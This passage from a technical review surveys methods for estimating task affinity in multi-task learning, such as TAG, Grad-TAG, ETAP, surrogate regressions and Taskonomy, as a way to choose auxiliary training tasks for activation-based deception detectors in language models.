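With one network for all three tasks, truth scores 0.015, the average of 0.05 and −0.02. Entailment scores 0.02 and tense scores 0.03, so the total for the three tasks is 0.065. With two networks, the best choice is to train one on truth and entailment and use it for both, and to train the other on truth and tense and use it only for tense, with truth purely as an auxiliary task. The total is then $0.05 + 0.03 + 0.04 = 0.12$.

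Because TAG averages affinities, the highest-scoring group for a single target is always the target and its one best partner. Adding a second helpful task lowers the score unless its affinity is just as high. TAG can therefore rank auxiliary tasks for a deception reader, but its group score does not indicate how many to use.

Fifty and colleagues tested TAG on nine attributes from CelebA, a collection of about 200,000 photographs of celebrities' faces. To find the best groups, they also trained a network on each of the 511 possible combinations of the nine tasks. The table shows the sum of the error percentages for the nine attributes. This total was 50.00 for one network trained on all nine tasks and 49.99 for nine separate networks.

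| Method of choosing groups | 2 networks | 3 networks | 4 networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between gradients | 49.86 | 50.63 | 49.51 |
| Training every pair of tasks | 49.73 | 49.73 | 49.73 |
| TAG | 49.66 | 49.52 | 49.49 |
| Best groups found | 49.37 | 48.92 | 48.57 |

TAG did better than the other two methods and took about a twenty-second of the time needed to train every pair. But the improvement is small. With four networks, it comes to 0.06 percentage points per attribute, about a third of what the best groups achieved. (The last row is somewhat flattering, because the researchers chose those groups by their test results.)

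The second test used five tasks on images of indoor scenes from a dataset called Taskonomy, such as estimating depth and finding edges. Training one network on all five tasks gave a total test loss of 0.594. TAG's groups reduced this to 0.529 with two networks and 0.525 with three. Most of this gain came from not training all the tasks together, since five separate networks had a loss of 0.535. Training every pair of tasks first gave a much better grouping into three networks, with a loss of 0.492, but took 2,008 more GPU-hours. Each figure comes from one run, so it is hard to tell how much of the smaller differences is noise.

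### Gradient similarity as a score

A simpler score is the cosine between two tasks' gradients, averaged over training. It ignores the sizes of the gradients and losses. On Taskonomy it produced the same groups as TAG, but on CelebA with three networks its groups did worse than training all nine tasks together.

Thakur, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Task Grouping Through Sample-wise Optimisation Landscape Analysis*, compare gradients without any joint training. Starting from random weights, they take one step on a single example for each task and measure the distance between the resulting sets of weights, which depends only on the difference between the gradients. They report choosing groups five times as fast as earlier methods, with comparable results. However, Fifty and colleagues found that all affinities were positive and similar in the first steps of training, which suggests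 that gradients at the very start may be of little use for distinguishing good partners from bad ones.

Gradients are also harder to compare when tasks use different inputs. Every CelebA photograph has labels for all nine attributes, so two gradients computed on the same photographs differ only because of the tasks. The tasks for activation oracles mostly use different texts. If the gradients for film reviews and for factual statements differ, the cause may be the texts rather than the questions.

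Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, studied gradient-based estimates of task affinity in models that predict the properties of molecules. When tasks had the same molecules, the cosines between their gradients closely matched the correlations between their labels. On a dataset of drug side effects, the two measures had a correlation of 0.94. They then split the molecules so that the tasks shared fewer of them. The correlation stayed above 0.65 when tasks shared more than 40% of their molecules, but fell below 0.25 when they shared less than 30%. When they trained pairs of tasks together, the gradient cosine had a correlation of 0.71 with the benefit of joint training.

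Two tasks that need the same direction will have similar gradients even when trained on separate samples from the same population, if the samples are large enough. Zhang and Cheng therefore go too far in concluding that gradients carry no information about how tasks are related when the tasks have no inputs in common. By their analysis, half of the decline came from using label correlations as the measure of relatedness, since these are less reliable when fewer molecules have both labels. A dataset of enzymes with an average overlap of about 20% still gave a correlation of 0.67, which they attribute to the pairs with more overlap. We can therefore infer little about readers from the 30% threshold, but gradient comparisons for readers may also be less reliable when tasks share few inputs. A builder can reduce this problem by asking several kinds of question about the same activations, wherever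 labels allow.

### Estimating whole training runs with Grad-TAG

Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, estimate the outcome of complete training runs instead of single steps. Their method, Grad-TAG, relies on the fact that fine-tuning often moves a model's weights only a short way from a good starting point. Over such a short distance, the model's output changes almost linearly with its weights. If $\theta^\star$ is the starting point and $W$ the weights after training on some subset of the tasks, then

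$$f_W(x) \approx f_{\theta^\star}(x) + \nabla f_{\theta^\star}(x) \cdot (W - \theta^\star)$$

For each example, the gradient $\nabla f_{\theta^\star}(x)$ is a fixed list of numbers. Finding the best $W$ for a subset of tasks is then an ordinary logistic regression with those numbers as inputs, which is far cheaper than training a network. The steps are:

1. Train a base model on all the tasks together.
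2. Compute the gradient of its output for every training example, and shrink each gradient by multiplying it by a random matrix. In one experiment this reduced 683,370 numbers to 200 while roughly preserving the products that the regression needs.
3. Pick a subset of tasks and fit a logistic regression to the shrunken gradients of its examples. The solution is an estimate of the weights that training on this subset would produce.
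4. Use those weights to predict the test examples of each task in the subset, and record the performance.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for many subsets, such as 2,000 random sets of ten tasks. The affinity of one task with another is the average performance on the first over all subsets that contain both.
6. Repeat everything with a few other base models, average the results, and sort the tasks into clusters with high affinity inside each.

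To check the linear approximation, Li and colleagues fine-tuned base models on random subsets of tasks. When the weights had moved by 10% of their original length, the approximation's relative squared error was 3.4% for a model that classifies members of a social network, and about 0.5% for the language models BERT and T5. About 94% of the fine-tuned models stayed within that distance.

The main test of Grad-TAG had 100 tasks, each predicting who belongs to a particular YouTube community. Grad-TAG estimated affinities with a relative error of 2.7% compared with fully trained models, using 32.8 times less computation. For affinities based on training just two tasks together, the error was 5.7% and the method used 45 times less computation. On another social network with 500 tasks, its errors were within 5% and it took 112 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 8,000 or more for full training.

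These figures understate the typical error because Li and colleagues divide the sum of squared errors by the sum of squared true affinities. An error of 2.7% means that a typical affinity is off by about 16% of its usual size ($\sqrt{0.027} \approx 0.16$). For pairs, the typical error is about 24%. The affinities are also levels of performance, not gains, so if joint training changes performance on a task by only a few per cent, errors of this size could hide the change.

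Li and colleagues also report a rank correlation of 0.96 between estimated and true affinities. But they define this correlation over performance on different tasks trained with the same partner, so it could be high just because some tasks are easier than others. Choosing auxiliary tasks requires comparing different partners for the same task.

The groups are better evidence because they show whether the estimates were good enough to use for grouping tasks. On four social networks with 100 tasks each, Grad-TAG's groups scored between 0.6 and 3 points higher than separate models on the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy. TAG's groups scored lower than separate models on all four networks. A method that trained models on sampled subsets of tasks came within 0.4 points of Grad-TAG, a difference well within the variation between runs, but needed over 30 times as much computation.

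One experiment used T5-Base, a small language model, with a LoRA adapter, which is similar to an activation oracle's setup. Grad-TAG estimated affinities with a relative error below 3% and used 42.6 times less computation than full training. But the 100 tasks were 100 instructions for the same dataset, so they were much more alike than reading film reviews and detecting lies. Tasks that differ more might move the weights further, which would make the linear approximation worse. The regression also suits yes/no questions better than the neighbouring-text task, because it needs a separate set of weights for each answer when there are more than two, and a language model has many thousands of possible next tokens.

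*Scalable Multi-Objective and Meta Reinforcement Learning via Gradient Estimation* (2025) extended the approach to reinforcement learning, again estimating performance on random subsets of tasks and clustering the results.

### Correcting gradient scores with measured results

Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, start with a cheap gradient score and correct it using a few real training runs. Their predictor, ETAP, estimates the gain for each task $t$ in a group $G$, defined as the relative fall in test loss compared with training on $t$ alone:

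$$y_{G \to t} = \frac{L_t^{\text{alone}} - L_t^{G}}{L_t^{\text{alone}}}$$

The researchers compute $\eta\, g_i \cdot g_j / L_j$ at every step of one joint run, with an extra term if the optimiser uses momentum. This score is the small-step approximation of TAG's affinity. It needs no trial steps because joint training already produces the gradients. As in TAG, the researchers average the score over the run and then over the other tasks in a group.

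Next they train models on a few groups and measure the actual gains. They fit a flexible curve that converts scores into gains, then a linear correction that depends on which tasks are in the group. For example, if the curve predicts a 3% gain for a group that includes the tense task, but such groups have tended to fall 2 points below the curve, the correction lowers the prediction to about 1%. The correction is penalized for being large, which keeps it from fitting noise in so few groups.

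Ayman and colleagues tested ETAP on four datasets. The table shows the correlation between predicted and actual gains for groups the predictor had not seen. MTGNet is a neural network that predicts gains from measured groups alone. Like ETAP, it learned from ten measured groups.

| Dataset | Tasks | TAG | MTGNet | ETAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 9 facial attributes | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| ETTm1 | 7 measurements from an electricity transformer | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
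| Chemical | 10 molecules' binding to peptides | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Ridership | 10 bus routes' passenger numbers | 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.74 |

The comparison with TAG is uneven, because TAG does not learn from measured gains. A fairer comparison uses only the raw scores for pairs of tasks. The correlations between these scores and actual gains ranged from 0.32 to 0.47 for ETAP and from 0.10 to 0.43 for TAG. Grad-TAG's pairwise scores did worst, with correlations of −0.27 on ETTm1 and −0.22 on Ridership. This fits the doubt about Grad-TAG's reported rank correlation, because a method can estimate performance fairly well and still fail to identify which partner task helps.

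The measured groups therefore account for much of ETAP's success. The correction for group membership raised the correlation from 0.31 to 0.45 on CelebA and from 0.36 to 0.50 on Chemical. The curve mattered more on ETTm1, where replacing it with a straight line lowered the pre-correction correlation from 0.84 to 0.45.

Better predictions led to only slightly better groups. Ayman and colleagues chose two, three and four groups on each dataset, and ETAP's groups had the lowest loss in 10 of the 12 comparisons. TAG's were better with two groups on CelebA and Ridership. Many of the differences were no larger than the variation between runs. For example, on ETTm1 with four groups, the losses were 3.89 for ETAP and 3.90 for TAG. With four groups on Chemical, ETAP only matched the loss from training all the tasks together.

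### Requirements and costs

All these methods compare the effects of tasks on the same weights, so the tasks must share weights, as they do in an oracle's adapter. Separate linear probes share no weights, so a builder would first have to train them as a single probe or give them a shared layer. The methods also need labelled examples of the target to compute its gradient or loss, which is a serious obstacle when the target is deception.

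| Method | Training runs | Other work | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | One joint run | Compare gradients for each pair | 140 GPU-hours more than TAG on Taskonomy |
| One-step distance | None | One step per task on single examples | About a fifth of the time of earlier methods |
| TAG | One joint run | Trial steps on each task | 6.88 hours on CelebA |
| Grad-TAG | One to five joint runs | One gradient per example, one regression per subset | 11.9 GPU-hours for 100 YouTube tasks |
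| ETAP | One joint run, 5 to 10 measured groups, and a separate model per task | Compare gradients for each pair | 2.51 hours on CelebA for the scores alone |

The two CelebA times come from Ayman and colleagues, who ran both methods on the same hardware. They report a saving of 46%, but the saving calculated from these times is 64%. The 2.51 hours don't include the measured groups or the separate models. With them, ETAP could easily take longer than TAG on a dataset this small.

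Even TAG would be practical for an oracle. Suppose a builder adds a labelled target to the nine datasets of Karvonen and colleagues and measures affinities at every tenth step. Each measurement requires ten trial steps, with a forward pass over the batch after each. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, an ordinary step takes as much as three forward passes and a measurement adds ten, so the whole run takes about a third longer. For Qwen3-8B, that means roughly 13 hours instead of 10, whereas training on every combination of the nine datasets would take more than 5,000 hours. Measuring ten groups for ETAP would add up to 100 hours, or less if the groups used fewer examples.

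### Are one-step effects short-sighted?

A task that helps at one of the thousands of steps in a training run may not help in the end. Fifty and colleagues give an example where the affinity is misleading after a single step. The target loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(x^2 + 10y^2)$, and the current weights are $x = -2$ and $y = -1$, so the loss is 7. A step on task $b$ alone lowers the loss to 6.96, and a step on task $c$ alone lowers it to 6.98, so $b$ has the higher affinity. But a step on the target and $b$ together lowers the loss to 6.09, and a step on the target and $c$ lowers it further, to 6.07. (These losses match a step size of 0.009, although the paper gives 0.09.) Task $b$ adds less to the joint step because it moves $y$ towards zero, which the target's own gradient already does, while $c$ moves $x$, where the target's gradient is weak.

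They also prove that the order cannot reverse in this way if the loss is convex, the gradients are equally long, and the cosine between the gradients of the target and the lower-scoring task is below a threshold. They call these assumptions mild, but in their own example the threshold is about −0.97 at the largest step size the theorem allows, so the guarantee then covers only lower-scoring tasks whose gradients point almost directly opposite the target's.

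Affinities also change during training. On CelebA, groups chosen using affinities averaged over the whole run beat random groups by a total of 5.13%. This fell to 3.67% using only the first quarter of the run, 4.31% using only the middle quarter, and 4.02% using only the final quarter. Averaging over the whole run therefore helps, but affinities from a single quarter are still useful.

Jeong and Yoon (2025), in *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization*, object that an average can hide such changes. They regroup the tasks during training and update one group after another on each batch. This lets them measure how each group affects the other tasks' losses from the ordinary updates, without trial steps. They report better results than earlier methods that adjust gradients or loss weights. Their approach changes the order of the updates but keeps every task in training, so it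 doesn't identify which tasks to leave out.

The most direct test of affinity for choosing auxiliary tasks is whether it finds a good partner for each task. Fifty and colleagues trained every pair of CelebA attributes and compared TAG's choice of partner with a random one. On average, TAG's choice improved accuracy by 1.8%, compared with 2.9% for the best possible choice. TAG chose the best partner for two of the nine attributes and the worst for one. For that one, the affinities from the other tasks were almost equal. A builder could check for near-equal affinities as a warning sign without any extra training.

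Fifty and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.93 between the gains from the partners TAG chose and the gains from the best partners. Much of that correlation comes from one attribute, which gained 8.38% in both cases. Without it, the correlation is 0.63, and the average gain is 1.0% for TAG's partners and 2.2% for the best partners.

Jiang and colleagues suggested that an auxiliary task can help by keeping a model from overfitting the target's training examples. One-step scores barely capture this benefit, even when averaged, because overfitting builds up over many steps on the target itself, and each score measures the effect of a single step on a different task. Measuring the loss on held-out examples makes little difference, because a step on another task's gradient affects training and held-out examples in much the same way. Fifty and colleagues found that affinities on the two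 kinds of data had a correlation of 0.98 and led to almost equally good groups.

The best task groups also depend on how the model is trained. Fifty and colleagues found the best groups at double the original learning rate, then used those groups at the original rate. Accuracy was 1.2% to 3.2% lower than with the groups that were best at the original rate. Choosing tasks by affinities from a short or low-compute trial run may therefore give the wrong tasks for the final reader. A cautious builder would use the affinities to make a shortlist, then fully train a few readers and compare them on the target.

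## Estimating task affinity from trained models and features

The most direct way to test whether one task helps another is to train models on both and measure the result. Two large studies of visual tasks did this. One trained on the tasks in sequence and the other trained on them together, and their results disagreed about which tasks help each other. Other researchers have trained models on a sample of task combinations and used the results to predict the rest, or compared the tasks' data and features without joint training. Sampling combinations has given better predictions. All of these estimates can fail when the network, the amount of data or the order of training changes.

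### Training in sequence and training together

In *Taskonomy*, Zamir, Sax and colleagues (2018) measured how well a network trained for one visual task transfers to another. Their 26 tasks included estimating depth, finding edges and classifying scenes. They collected four million indoor images from about 600 buildings and labeled every image for every task, so differences in transfer could not come from differences in the images.

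They first trained a separate network for each task. Each network had an encoder, which turns an image into a set of features, and a decoder, which turns the features into an answer. To measure transfer from task $s$ to task $t$, they froze the encoder $E_s$ and trained a small readout network $D$ to predict the correct answers $f_t(I)$ for images $I$:

$$D_{s \to t} = \arg\min_{D}\; \mathbb{E}_I\big[L_t\big(D(E_s(I)),\, f_t(I)\big)\big]$$

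The readout has only two layers and trains on at most 16,000 images, compared with 120,000 for the original networks, so it can do well only if the encoder already makes the necessary information easy to extract. A linear probe tests much the same thing in a language model.

Because losses on different tasks have different scales, Zamir and colleagues compared sources by counting wins. If the readout from source A beats the readout from source B on 75% of test images, A gets a ratio of 3 to 1 over B, and a standard calculation turns these ratios into one score per source. Surprisingly, surface normals (the direction each surface faces) were a better source for depth than depth was for surface normals, even though normals can be calculated from depth by simple differentiation. The scores barely changed when the researchers varied the size of the networks fourfold and the readout's training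 data sixteenfold. The study took about 3,000 readouts and 47,886 GPU-hours.

Standley, Zamir and colleagues (2019), in *Which Tasks Should Be Learned Together in Multi-task Learning?*, used the same images but trained on the tasks jointly. They trained a network on each of the 31 possible combinations of five tasks. For each pair, they compared the joint network with two separate networks of half the size, so that both options used the same amount of computation. The table compares some of their results for a small network with the transfer scores from *Taskonomy*.

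| Pair of tasks | Transfer score | Average change from joint training |
|---|---|---|
| Depth and surface normals | 1.92 | −0.5% |
| Object labels and surface normals | 1.83 | −1.4% |
| Object labels and edges | 0.70 | −15.8% |
| Edges and surface normals | 0.12 | +4.0% |

The pair with the highest transfer score did slightly worse when trained together than when trained separately, and the pair that gained most from joint training had one of the lowest transfer scores. Across all ten pairs, the correlation between transfer score and gain from joint training was −0.12. It was also slightly negative with a larger network (−0.14), with 5% of the data (−0.24) and with a different set of five tasks (−0.15).

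However, this correlation is based on only ten pairs. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.70 to 0.55, and removing one pair, object labels and edges, changes the correlation from −0.12 to −0.54. These results show that transfer scores are an unreliable guide to joint training, but not that the two are unrelated.

It makes sense that readout and joint-training results would differ. A readout tests whether the finished features of one task contain the information needed for another. In joint training, both tasks shape the features at once, so they can compete for capacity, and one task's loss can dominate the other's. Training with surface normals improved the other task in 15 of the 16 pairs that included them, but performance on surface normals usually got worse.

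Joint-training results also depended heavily on the setup. The small network's gains correlated at only 0.08 with the large network's. With 5% of the data, most tasks did worse when they shared a network, contrary to the common assumption that joint training helps most when data are scarce.

Someone building a reader therefore has to choose a training method before measuring affinity. If they have a few deception labels, they can train on auxiliary tasks first and fine-tune on deception afterwards, and a transfer score is the better guide for this method. They can also mix the deception examples with everything else, but then only joint runs measure the right effect. If they have no deception labels, as with the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues, success depends both on how the auxiliary tasks affect each other and on whether the resulting reader transfers, and neither kind of affinity measures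 both.

### Predicting the results of untrained combinations

Training on every combination soon becomes impossible, since $k$ auxiliary tasks have $2^k$ subsets. Standley and colleagues tried two shortcuts. The first stopped each run after a pass through a fifth of the data. The losses at that point correlated at 0.49 with the final losses, and the groups chosen this way were usually good but sometimes well short of the best. The second trained networks only on single tasks and pairs, then predicted a task's loss in a larger group by averaging its losses in the pairs. If a task has a loss of 0.1 with one partner and 0.6 with another, the predicted loss with both is 0.35. This nearly matched the best groups, but with five tasks it still required training about half of the possible networks.

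Averaging pairs assumes that a task has the same effect in any company. Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, instead measured larger combinations and fitted a simple model to the results. They draw $n$ random subsets $S_1, \dots, S_n$ of the auxiliary tasks, all of the same size. For each subset they train a model on those tasks and the target together, and record the loss $f(S_i)$ on labelled target examples. Then they fit a score $\theta_j$ for each auxiliary task by linear regression:

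$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_\theta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\sum_{j \in S_i}\theta_j - f(S_i)\Big)^2$$

The fitted regression, or surrogate model, predicts the loss for a new subset by summing its tasks' scores. The researchers keep every task whose score is below a threshold, which they choose by testing on target data.

Here is a small case with three auxiliary tasks and invented losses. Training on the target alone gives a loss of 0.45.

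| Auxiliary tasks trained with the target | Target loss (invented) |
|---|---|
| Truth and entailment | 0.40 |
| Truth and tense | 0.50 |
| Entailment and tense | 0.54 |

The losses for the three pairs total 1.44. Each task's score is counted in two of those losses, so the three scores add up to half the total, or 0.72. Subtracting a pair's loss from 0.72 gives the score of the task not in that pair, which is 0.18 for truth, 0.22 for entailment and 0.32 for tense. Keeping only tasks that score below 0.25 leaves truth and entailment.

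All three scores are positive, even though some of the tasks help, because the regression has no constant term. The scores therefore have to account for the entire loss, including the 0.45 the target has by itself. Subtracting half of that from each score gives −0.045 for truth, −0.005 for entailment and +0.095 for tense, where a negative score means that the task helps. Without this correction, the predicted loss would be 0.18 for truth alone and 0.72 for all three tasks, because the second set is larger. With it, the predictions are 0.405 and 0.495. The correction doesn't change the order of the tasks.

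The predictions still assume that the tasks' effects are additive. If training on all three tasks gave a loss of 0.42, the tense task would do much less harm alongside the other two than the regression predicts. A builder could not detect this from the three pairs, because three scores can always fit three losses exactly. Checking the fit requires more subsets than tasks.

Li, Nguyen and Zhang ran this check on language tasks, on text classification with several unreliable sources of labels, and on predicting income from census data. On subsets not used to fit the regression, the rank correlation between predicted and actual performance averaged 0.8 over 16 targets. Predictions of whether a subset would help or harm the target had an F1 score of about 0.8 and stayed accurate for subsets of up to 20 tasks. Scores based on single tasks or pairs did much worse. The method needed at most eight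 subsets per auxiliary task, so the computation it requires grows in proportion to the number of tasks.

It also needs labelled target examples. The researchers measure every $f(S_i)$ on the same examples, so adding more subsets cannot make up for having too few examples. With 40 examples, an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about 6 points, although part of this error cancels when comparing two auxiliary tasks.

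### Higher-order affinity

A related score comes from Li, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Boosting Multitask Learning on Graphs through Higher-Order Task Affinities*. They train on random subsets in the same way but take an average instead of fitting a regression. If $f_i(S)$ is the performance on task $i$ of a model trained on subset $S$, the affinity of task $j$ to task $i$ is the average over the $n_{i,j}$ sampled subsets that contain both:

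$$\theta_{i,j} = \frac{1}{n_{i,j}}\sum_{k:\,\{i,j\}\subseteq S_k} f_i(S_k)$$

In the invented case, the average target loss is 0.45 for the pairs that include truth, 0.47 for those with entailment and 0.52 for those with tense. The order is the same as in the regression, and the gaps are half as large. Averaging and regression always rank the auxiliary tasks in the same order when the subsets all have the same size and every task appears equally often with every other. Averaging has the advantage that each run supplies a measurement for every task in the subset, which gives a table of affinities that a clustering algorithm can divide into groups. Grad-TAG later estimated the same kind of average from gradients, without training on each subset.

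The researchers had good reason to look beyond pairs of tasks. On the YouTube tasks later used to test Grad-TAG, they combined one target with only auxiliary tasks that had helped it in pairs, and performance on the target began to fall after about two additions. In another test, an auxiliary task that harmed the target still harmed it as the researchers widened the network's hidden layer from 32 units to 2,048, so a shortage of capacity is unlikely to explain that case.

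They also used the affinities to predict whether a new subset would harm the target, with an F1 score above 0.8 for subsets of up to 20 tasks. TAG's scores and averages of pairs became less accurate as the subsets grew. But the predictor was a logistic regression fitted to the outcomes of 2,000 measured subsets, with a separate weight for each auxiliary task. These weights can compensate for any rescaling of the affinities, so without a penalty on large weights, any set of nonzero affinities would give the same predictions. The predictor's success is therefore better evidence for measuring many subsets than for this formula.

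Comparing the groups is fairer. On four social networks, groups based on higher-order affinity performed 2.5% better on average than groups based on the two older kinds of score.

### Predictors built from task features

Before developing ETAP, Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka tried to predict the gain from joint training using up to 70 simple features of the tasks (*Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction*, 2023). These included the number of examples, the spread of the labels, the distance between two tasks' inputs, and how quickly the loss fell when a network trained on one task alone. Their four datasets covered exam results at 139 schools, the binding of peptides to 35 molecules, 29 minefields and the symptoms of 42 patients with Parkinson's disease. Each school, molecule, minefield or patient was a separate task.

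They trained on every pair of tasks in each dataset, including 9,591 pairs for the schools, and tested how well each feature predicted the gain. Single-task learning curves and distances between the tasks' inputs were useful on all four datasets, but TAG's affinity was not generally useful. The result for input distances is encouraging for activation readers, because computing these distances requires only unlabelled activations. But a predictor still has to learn how much weight to give each distance from measured gains, which require labels.

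Gains were harder to predict for larger groups. A predictor using the average gain of the pairs in a group explained 43% of the variation in the group's gain for the molecules, but only 22% for the patients, 9% for the schools and 2% for the minefields.

The researchers then used a predictor with several features to speed up a random search. The search repeatedly moves one task to another group, and usually skips training the new groups if their predicted loss is higher than the current loss. This reduced the total error for the schools to 78.7, compared with 86.5 for separate models and 116.3 for one model trained on all the schools. The best ordinary clustering had a slightly lower loss than the search on all four datasets (76.9 for the schools, for example), although the paper reports that the search beat it. The comparison favours clustering, because it sets the best of more than a hundred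 clusterings against the search's average. Still, the result suggests that training many plausible groups can work as well as predicting which groups will be good.

### Scores from frozen features

Researchers can avoid most of this training by examining existing models. *LogME* (You, Liu and colleagues, 2021) scores a trained model by how well a linear model could predict the target's labels from the trained model's features. The method runs the trained model on $n$ target examples with labels $y$ and collects their features $F$.

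Fitting the best weights and checking the error would be misleading. With 4,096 features and 40 examples, a linear model can usually fit any labels perfectly. LogME (the logarithm of maximum evidence) instead averages over all possible weights $w$:

$$\text{LogME} = \frac{1}{n}\,\max_{\alpha,\beta}\;\log \int p(w \mid \alpha)\; p(y \mid F, w, \beta)\, dw$$

The constant $\alpha$ controls how large the weights are likely to be, and $\beta$ controls how closely the predictions should match the labels. A model scores well if a wide range of plausible weights, rather than a few finely tuned ones, gives roughly the right labels. The calculation was up to 3,000 times faster than fine-tuning each model.

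LogME ranks models, so using it to choose auxiliary tasks would mean training one small oracle per task and scoring each oracle's features on labelled examples of deception. It could not help choose tasks for a linear probe, because a probe's features are the subject model's own activations, which are the same for every auxiliary task. For a probe, LogME could only help choose the layer.

Another approach compares the features of two trained models. Dwivedi and Roig (2019), in *Representation Similarity Analysis for Efficient Task taxonomy & Transfer Learning*, pass the same images through both models and check whether images with similar features in one also have similar features in the other. They found that this similarity was related to transfer performance. The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) reports that the method is orders of magnitude faster than *Taskonomy*.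 The comparison needs no labels, but one of the two models must already perform the target task, and the builder lacks such a model for deception.

### Intermediate tasks for language models

Language researchers found that fine-tuning a model on an auxiliary task, called an intermediate task, before the target task sometimes helped. *Intermediate-Task Transfer Learning with Pretrained Models for Natural Language Understanding* (Pruksachatkun, Phang and colleagues, 2020) tested 11 intermediate tasks with 10 target tasks, using the language model RoBERTa and three runs per pair. The intermediate task lowered the score on the target in 62 of the 110 pairs.

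| Intermediate task | Training examples | Average change over 10 targets |
|---|---|---|
| CosmosQA: causes and effects in blog posts | 25,588 | +2.6 |
| HellaSwag: choosing how a passage continues | 39,905 | +2.0 |
| MNLI: whether one sentence follows from another | 392,702 | +0.7 |
| SST-2: whether a film review is positive | 67,349 | −0.4 |
| QQP: whether two questions mean the same | 363,846 | −7.1 |
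| SocialIQA: emotions and social situations | 33,410 | −7.9 |
| CCG: grammatical tags for each word | 38,015 | −9.9 |

Tasks that required inference and reasoning did best overall, and skill at simple tasks such as detecting a verb's tense was less closely related to performance on the target tasks. Neither the amount of data nor an obvious resemblance between tasks explains the results. For example, CosmosQA and SocialIQA both consist of multiple-choice questions about everyday common sense, but CosmosQA raised the score on MultiRC, a reading comprehension test, by 10.1 points, while SocialIQA lowered it by 10.6.

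Some of the harm may have little to do with how the tasks are related. After training on QQP, the model's score at recognising parts of speech fell from 98.1 to less than 1, even with fine-tuning on that task, which suggests that the intermediate training had damaged the model. Pruksachatkun and colleagues suspect that forgetting what the model had learned in pretraining affected part of their results. Sequential training is especially prone to this because nothing in the second stage preserves what the model knew before the first.

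Vu and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring and Predicting Transferability across NLP Tasks*, studied 33 language tasks and found that transfer produced larger gains when there was little target data. But scarce data doesn't guarantee a gain. Pruksachatkun and colleagues' smallest target task had only 250 training examples, but RoBERTa already scored 99.1 on it, and all 11 intermediate tasks lowered the score.

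Vu and colleagues also represented each task as a vector, called a task embedding, and used the vectors to predict which source tasks would help a target task. *Analysis and Prediction of NLP models via Task Embeddings* (2021) extended this idea to 101 tasks. It learned their embeddings during joint training, then predicted a new task's embedding from known aspects of the task, without labelled examples. This is closer than the other scores to what a builder of deception readers needs. But the prediction relies on patterns among the 101 tasks, which are all ordinary text classification, and detecting deception from activations could fall well outside those patterns.

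### Choosing proportions

Most of these methods treat a task as either in the mixture or out of it. Much of the research on training data since 2025 has been about proportions instead. A data mixing law predicts a model's loss on one kind of text from the share of each kind in the training data. Researchers train small models on various mixtures, fit the law to the results, and choose the shares with the lowest predicted loss. Dai and Zheng (2026), in *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws*, give two examples, the first from Ye and colleagues (2025) and the second from Shukor and colleagues (2026):

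$$L_i \approx c_i + k_i \exp\Big(\sum_j t_{ij} h_j\Big) \qquad\qquad L_i \approx E_i + \Big(\sum_j C_{ij}\, h_j^{\gamma_{ij}}\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $h_j$ is the share of source $j$, the shares add up to 1, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. In the exponential law, the exponent is a weighted average of the $t_{ij}$, so for a single target the lowest predicted loss always comes from giving the whole budget to the source with the lowest $t_{ij}$. TAG's group score had a similar limitation. Under the other law, if the constants are positive and the exponents $\gamma_{ij}$ are below 1, each further increase in a source's share helps less than the one before, and the lowest predicted loss comes from giving every source some share. A builder with one target property should therefore check whether the recommended allocation comes from the data or just from the form of the law.

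Dai and Zheng attribute the interactions between sources to competition for model capacity. They assume that all sources share common skills, such as basic grammar, and that each also has its own rare skills. A model can learn only a limited number of skills. When the share of code increases, for example, rare coding skills become more valuable in training and displace rare skills from other sources. If the model learns the skills of source $i$ in order of frequency up to rank $x_i$, the remaining loss on that source is $c_i x_i^{-b_i}$, where $b_i$ depends on how quickly the skills become rarer. The number of examples also affects the best mixture, which shifts towards sources that are harder to learn.

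Their law has fewer fitted constants than earlier ones and predicts losses more accurately. Fitting it on small models also yielded good mixtures for larger ones. If competition for capacity works the same way in other networks, it would help explain why the gains Standley and colleagues measured changed so much with network size.

These laws describe pretraining on sources such as books and code. A builder could fit one to an oracle's training tasks, since they share a single text loss, but a lower loss on the training questions might not raise AUROC on deception. Dai and Zheng raise the same problem for language models, where it isn't obvious how to translate predicted loss into performance on practical tasks.

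### The "It's a Match!" benchmark

With so many scores available, Azorin, Gallo and colleagues (2023), in *"It's a Match!" A Benchmark of Task Affinity Scores for Joint Learning*, compared six of them on the same tasks. They used the five visual tasks and the small network design of Standley and colleagues, with about 726,000 images. For a target $a$ and a partner $b$, they defined the real gain from joint training as

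$$G(a \mid b) = \frac{L_a^{\text{alone}} - L_a^{\text{joint}}}{L_a^{\text{joint}}}$$

and measured it for all 20 combinations of target and partner. Twelve of the gains were negative.

Three of the scores compare finished models or known relationships: distance in the similarity tree from *Taskonomy*, similarity between two models' features, and whether two models rely on the same parts of an image. Two others, the gradient cosine and the one-step affinity of Fifty and colleagues, come from joint training runs. Azorin and colleagues proposed the sixth, label injection, which gives a model the correct answer to the partner task as an extra input and measures how much this lowers the loss on the target task.

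| Score | Correlation with gains, all pairs | Average rank correlation per target | Best partners found, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the similarity tree | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Parts of the image used | 0.08 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Similarity of features | −0.15 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Label injection | 0.47 | 0.47 | 4 |
| Gradient cosine | −0.08 | 0.40 | 1 |
| One-step affinity | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0 |

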